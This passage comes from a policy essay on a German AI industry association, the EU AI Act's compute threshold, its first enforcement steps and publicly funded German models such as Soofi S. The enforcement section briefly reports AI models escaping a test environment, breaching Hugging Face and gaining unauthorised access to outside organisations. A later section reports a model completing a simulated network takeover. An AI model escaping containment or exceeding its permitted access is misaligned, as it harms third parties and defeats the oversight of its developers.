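Lawmakers had practical reasons to choose this compute threshold. Developers can calculate training compute before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It is also harder to manipulate than a test score. Because a training run of this size is expensive, the threshold exempts nearly all startups without any rule about headcount or revenue. It therefore comes close to meeting the association's request for duties proportionate to a company's resources.

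The weakness of a compute threshold is that better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Suppose they halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 2 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would have been in the stricter class, but two years later a developer could build an equally capable model with 5 × 10^24 operations and stay outside it.

The association was right that a fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of capability as long as algorithms keep improving. But under the Act, exceeding 10^25 creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account benchmark results and the number of business users, and it can change the threshold as algorithms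 improve. These powers address much of the complaint about inflexibility, if the Commission uses them quickly enough, but they also make the rules less predictable for developers whose models fall just below the threshold.

A better single measure than compute is hard to find, and leading developers are still arguing about one three years after the association asked for a future-proof criterion. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers base voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs, but it leaves out the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities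 for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The outcome on the other points was mixed for the association. Providers of general-purpose models must now give information to the companies that build on their models, as the November statement had asked, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. But all providers must publish a summary of their training content, which goes further than the association wanted on copyright. The Act also kept the class of models with systemic risk.

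### The first enforcement cases

One reason for imposing binding rules on developers is efficiency, since one developer can fix a fault that would otherwise reappear in thousands of products. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 added another reason. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

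In neither case had a customer chosen a risky application. A law that regulated only high-risk uses would have had no deployer to hold responsible, and only the developer could have prevented the breach. Existing laws against hacking, which someone who shares the association's view might consider sufficient, work less well when no person intended the attack, and they apply only after the damage is done.

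The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office found both companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies, but said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

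Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, as of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The investigations might fail because the Act exempts research, which some lawyers argue includes tests inside a laboratory. Neither side stressed this problem in 2023. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could respond that the breaches show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act's model rules might not cover the incidents that best show why they are needed.

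The outcome of these cases cannot settle Abbou's claim about European developers, because both companies are large and American, and an investigation of OpenAI does not show what documentation costs a startup in Germany.

### "Doom and gloom" in 2023, cyberattacks in 2026

While Parliament was finishing Article 28b, newspapers were covering a wider debate about catastrophic risk. In March 2023, more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). On 30 May, more than 350 researchers and executives declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton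 (Goudarzi, 2023).

No comment by Bienert on either text is known, and no position can be inferred from that. His nearest remark is in the foreword to the July paper, where he urged regulators to "avoid unrealistic doom and gloom in the political debate" and instead find practical solutions to the "real risks and threats posed by AI". He did not mention extinction or say which fears he considered unrealistic. Given the timing, he may have meant the May statement, but he could equally have meant Parliament's general caution about AI.

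Other people connected to the association were more specific. Detlef Eckert, a consultant who helped write the July paper, thought regulators were falling into a "doomsday scenario trap" by treating AI in general as a risk. In April, Tina Klüwer had submitted her view to the Bundestag's research committee in *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT* (Klüwer, 2023), where she described ChatGPT as a software tool with no intentions or will of its own. She saw error and misuse as the main risks, and argued that the danger came from criminals with access to the tools, not from the models themselves. She advised strongly against regulating algorithms. The paper names her employer, K.I.E.Z., and the association, but she presented the assessment as her own, and it is not evidence of what Bienert thought.

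By May 2026, when Rothe chaired the association, it was describing models in very different terms. Rothe, Abbou and the two heads of its cybersecurity working group signed a letter, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), that calls AI-driven cyberattacks an immediate security matter and no longer a future scenario. Their main evidence was a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's model Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack.

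The signatories asked for European AI systems that detect and repel such attacks, and for a national task force of experts from business, research and the security agencies. They wanted Germany's cybersecurity strategy to treat models as both targets and weapons. They also asked for public money to evaluate models and "red-team" them, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous abilities and weak points.

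The letter concerns attacks by states and criminals. It does not adopt the extinction statement's position, discuss AI escaping human control, or ask for new legal duties on developers. Most of its demands involve public spending, some of which could go to the association's members.

Even so, the letter is hard to reconcile with the association's earlier focus on applications. Nobody would market Mythos as a tool for taking over company networks, so a regulator who waited for a declared high-risk use would learn about this ability too late. The AI Act's preamble already lists offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks of general-purpose models, the category the association opposed in 2023.

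Evaluators also need access to the model. The signatories complained that Europe had no access to Mythos and therefore no reliable picture of what it could do. Public funding would pay for the evaluators but would not oblige an American company to give them access. Since August 2026 the Commission has had powers to evaluate general-purpose models, which could solve the problem for models on the European market. If a developer keeps a model off that market, Europe would probably still depend on the developer's cooperation.

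## The campaign for European AI models and public investment

Bienert had warned about dependence on foreign models long before Mythos. In August 2020, the summer OpenAI presented GPT-3, he told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that there was a risk of a monopoly in large language models. He wanted politicians to support a comparable, openly available technology in Germany or Europe. He put the quotation at the top of his May 2024 statement to the Bundestag.

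The warning came more than two years before ChatGPT. No company has a monopoly in 2026, and developers in France, China and Abu Dhabi offer models anyone can download. But he was right that European companies would come to depend heavily on American ones.

### LEAM and the €300 million

The association founded LEAM in 2021 to get such models built in Europe. About 40 representatives of business, research and civil society worked on a first concept paper, according to KI Bundesverband (2023). The economics ministry then commissioned the association to study whether the plan was feasible, so the project's main advocate led its assessment. The association's partners in the study included the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a Fraunhofer institute, and two companies where Bienert worked during his presidency, Alexander Thamm GmbH and Merantix Momentum.

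KI Bundesverband published the study *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* in January 2023. In the foreword, Bienert compares large models to Google's search engine, which Europe had tried and failed to match. He asks readers to imagine that Elon Musk bought Google's parent company, and to consider whether they could still make sensible use of the internet without its services.

The association proposed a computing centre with about 4,500 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. It based the design on Nvidia's Selene supercomputer, which could train a model the size of GPT-3 in a week to a week and a half. A publicly funded institute would train models and release them as open source. 80% of the computer's capacity would go to non-commercial research and development, to comply with EU state aid rules. A separate company, which could pay more than public-sector salaries, would sell computing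 time, advice and help with adapting models.

The hardware would cost €260 million. Electricity, rent and 60 staff would bring the total to about €380 million over four years, or €95 million a year. The association estimated two kinds of income, from selling a fifth of the computing time at cost and from consultants' fees, at about €20 million a year combined. Public or private backers would have had to provide most of the rest, and then pay for new hardware once the old chips wore out or became obsolete.

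The better-known figure of €300 million comes from the 2022 concept paper, which also included about €20 million a year for running costs. Over four years the total is also €380 million, but the two estimates divide it differently. A Bundestag committee mentioned only the €300 million when it asked experts in May 2023 whether the state should help finance the investment. Doris Weßels, a professor at Kiel University of Applied Sciences, answered yes in her written statement, because American and Chinese companies dominated the market through their capital and infrastructure.

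The government was more cautious. In its March 2023 reply to questions from the AfD, *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz*, it considered the €300 million plausible but rejected the association's view that a lack of computing power acutely threatened Germany's digital sovereignty. It was still examining whether and how to support LEAM, and was also considering existing computing centres. The research ministry had committed €55 million up to 2025 to four AI service centres, which offer computing power and advice to researchers and companies.

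### The statement of May 2024

Fourteen months later, Bienert told the Bundestag's research committee that European developers still lacked a dedicated computing infrastructure. He put private investment in AI in 2023 at about $67 billion in the United States, $11 billion in the EU and the United Kingdom together, and just under $1.9 billion in Germany. Over the same period, he said, the EU had concentrated mainly on regulation, and the AI Act negotiations had taken hundreds if not thousands of person-years that could not go into European innovation.

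The order of Bienert's argument suggests that regulation had caused the investment gap, though he did not quite claim this. The dates make it unlikely, since the Act was not yet in force in the year his figures covered. Investors could have held back in anticipation, but the association had already demanded more funding in 2018, well before the Commission proposed the law. His European figure also includes the United Kingdom, which had left the EU.

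The lost working time cannot explain much of the gap either. The LEAM study budgeted €150,000 per employee, so 1,000 person-years would cost €150 million. That would have paid for more than half of LEAM's hardware, but it is about 0.3% of the difference between American and European investment in 2023. Also, many of the people who negotiated the Act were officials and lawyers, who were unlikely to have trained models instead.

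His argument about computing power is stronger. European companies rented it from American cloud providers, so much of the revenue went abroad. Europe had no cloud company of its own that could invest in AI on the same scale. Bienert wanted the state to fill the gap as an "anchor investor", committing money early so that others would follow, and as an "anchor customer", giving young companies dependable orders. He called for a few large projects that other companies could grow around, instead of many small grants.

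Bienert also argued that computing power and foundation models should be open to everyone, like motorways. The comparison partly holds for models, because a thousand companies can use copies of a trained model without getting in each other's way. That is a good reason to fund a model publicly and give it away. But motorways last for decades and have to be built where they are used, while a model can be out of date within a year or two, and a German company can download a foreign one for free. Chips also age quickly. The association noted in its own study that the Nvidia chip it had used for its calculations would be replaced that same year.

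He was optimistic about German research and said that a German scientist had invented the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Eight researchers at Google published that design in 2017, so the example is better evidence of who could pay for such research than of where it was strongest.

### Verdicts on federal AI policy

Bienert usually approved of the federal government's aims but complained about the pace. When the research ministry published an action plan for AI in August 2023, he welcomed the priority it gave to supercomputers but warned that sufficient money had to come soon. KI Bundesverband (2023) pointed out that the government had raised the budget for its AI strategy to €5 billion in 2020 but had spent only €1.28 billion by May 2023. The government itself had given a figure of €3.5 billion in March 2023, but even against that lower total, most of the money was still unspent.

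This is good evidence that ministries were slow, but it complicates the case for larger budgets, because a ministry that cannot spend the money it has will not build a computing centre faster if parliament gives it more. In response, the association proposed pooling the ministries' funds for a few flagship projects. It also objected to cuts in the draft budget for 2024.

In April 2025 the new coalition promised to strengthen AI infrastructure and make the state an anchor customer of the digital economy, the role Bienert had asked for a year earlier. KI Bundesverband reported that Bienert praised both plans and again called for rapid action. Abbou added that the association would judge the government by its promises.

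### SOOFI and its first model

The state eventually funded a project of the kind Bienert had asked for, and he now runs it. The association coordinates the project's consortium, SOOFI, whose members include DFKI, two Fraunhofer institutes, several universities and the companies ellamind and Merantix Momentum. *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) reported that the economics ministry contributed about €20 million. That is roughly a twentieth of LEAM's budget. The money came from the EU's NextGenerationEU fund, according to Soofi (2026).

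SOOFI rents its computing power, one of the two options in the LEAM study. Leibniz University Hannover awarded the contract to Deutsche Telekom, which operates an AI data centre in Munich. TelecomDrive put the contract's value in the tens of millions, so the project's full cost may well be above €20 million. The original goal was a model with about 100 billion parameters.

The first model, Soofi S, has 31.6 billion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only some of its parameters, about 3.2 billion, for each token, and so needs less computing power to run. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the consortium trained it on about 27 trillion tokens between 24 March and 13 May 2026, using up to 512 Nvidia GPUs. They list Bienert as an adviser. If one counts only the active parameters,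 the training took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

The consortium documents its training data source by source, in far more detail than the public summary that the Act requires. This is easier for SOOFI than for a company like Aleph Alpha, because a publicly funded project that gives its model away has few trade secrets to protect.

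Soofi S was not yet generally available in early September 2026. The consortium announced the model in June, and news reports in July described it as released. On the model's download page, however, Soofi called it a closed beta for selected partners and "not an open release". Soofi promised a permissive licence and unrestricted access for the final version. Ermisch reported on 7 September that the consortium was still preparing the general release.

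### How good is Soofi S?

For its size, Soofi S does well on the consortium's own tests. Droste and colleagues compared it with 15 other base models, which have not yet been trained to hold a conversation or follow instructions. Soofi S had the highest overall scores in English and German among "fully open" models, whose developers publish their data, methods and parameters. It also matched or beat every publicly backed European model in the comparison on every German test.

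How far Soofi S trails the best "open-weight" models of similar size, which anyone can download but not necessarily reconstruct, depends on the task. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that it tied with Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 61.2 points on a test of regional knowledge about Germany. On competition mathematics in German, it scored 56, against 76.5 for the Qwen model and 65.6 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. It was also weak at recalling facts. It correctly picked out the most frequent words in texts of more than 32,000 tokens only about 3% of the time, while an Nvidia model with the same architecture managed at least 60%. That weakness matters because Soofi S is meant for long technical documents, though the two models did about equally well on the other long-text tasks.

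Users who examined the published training data found that it included reworded questions from GPQA, a science test on which the consortium had evaluated the model. The consortium removed GPQA from the comparison, and the ranking stayed the same. Its members argued that outsiders could find the mistake only because the data were public. This is a fair defence of openness, though it also means the team had missed the problem during training. Ellamind, a member of the consortium, then confirmed the results with questions it had kept secret, but an outside test would be more convincing.

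Other critics thought the consortium had trained such a small model for too long. A rule of thumb from Google DeepMind recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, and Soofi S was trained on more than 800. Michael Fromm, one of the project's technical leads, replied that the rule does not carry over to mixtures of experts. The rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget and does not account for the cost of running it afterwards, so a company that will send a model millions of documents may prefer a small one trained for longer.

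Larger free models are already available. On 3 September 2026, a research institute in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, under a licence that allows commercial use. The largest has 375 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as Soofi S. However, Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *K2 Horizon* that the institute had not yet published the training data it had promised.

### Objections to state-funded models

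One objection is that Germany cannot spend enough to matter. The association wrote in 2023 that 4,500 GPUs would bring Germany level with the large American cloud companies. The EU now plans "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 GPUs each, at a cost of €3–5 billion, according to ATHENE's *Cybernation Deutschland KI Roadmap*. Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025) calculated in *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* that even one of these would be at least 50 times smaller than the largest clusters announced by companies elsewhere. They concluded that Germany should make computing power a priority across all ministries. But the same figures could persuade a finance minister to stop competing on scale and fund cheaper, specialised models, which is closer to what SOOFI has done.

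Others doubt that dependence is as dangerous as Bienert says. The Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a German centre for public-sector IT, considers the risk in the federal administration manageable. Most language models there run on the government's own hardware, and officials can replace them with low to moderate effort.

Bienert's best reply is that in June 2026 American authorities cut off companies outside the United States overnight from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. He told Ermisch that this had been a wake-up call. A company that had built its products on Fable 5 could not simply move the model to its own servers.

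The episode is a strong argument for keeping a model that nobody can switch off, but any downloaded model meets that need, including K2 Horizon or one from Mistral. Other advantages, such as better German, local expertise and training data that users can inspect, have to justify paying to train another one in Germany. Soofi S also could not replace a leading American model, since its overall scores are close to those of ordinary models with 14 to 27 billion parameters.

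SOOFI also depends on American technology. It trained Soofi S on Nvidia chips, with Nvidia's software, an unmodified Nvidia architecture and large amounts of data that Nvidia had prepared. Nvidia cannot take back what it has already published, so the finished model is safe. But a larger successor would need more chips, and a data centre in Munich would offer no protection if the United States restricted their export.

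State funding may also hurt private developers. In October 2026 Aleph Alpha presented Kolibri, a specialised language model for public administration and industry, as Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported. SOOFI is targeting the same customers with a free model. However, Bienert had promised in the LEAM study to work closely with Aleph Alpha, and other startups would benefit from a free model they could build on. Aleph Alpha's agreement to form a transatlantic company with the Canadian developer Cohere also shows the limits of relying on private companies for sovereignty.

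Weßels supported public funding in 2023 but had doubts about how governments would provide it. As far as she knew, all of the European Commission's attempts at public-private partnerships in this field had failed, and she wanted to know why. She also warned against small, competing projects. Europe now has several, including EuroLLM and Latvia's TildeOpen, both funded by the EU, and OpenEuroLLM, which plans models for 35 languages. The projects serve different languages, which justifies some of the overlap, but Europe's approach is still closer to the scattered funding Bienert criticised than to the single flagship he proposed.

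In June 2026 he argued that "whoever controls the foundation models controls a central part of future digital value creation", as quoted in DFKI's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*. He had made much the same argument in 2020, before SOOFI existed, but he now makes it as the head of a consortium that needs money for larger models. One of these, Soofi L, was already in training in July, but in September Ermisch still described the project's continuation as conditional.
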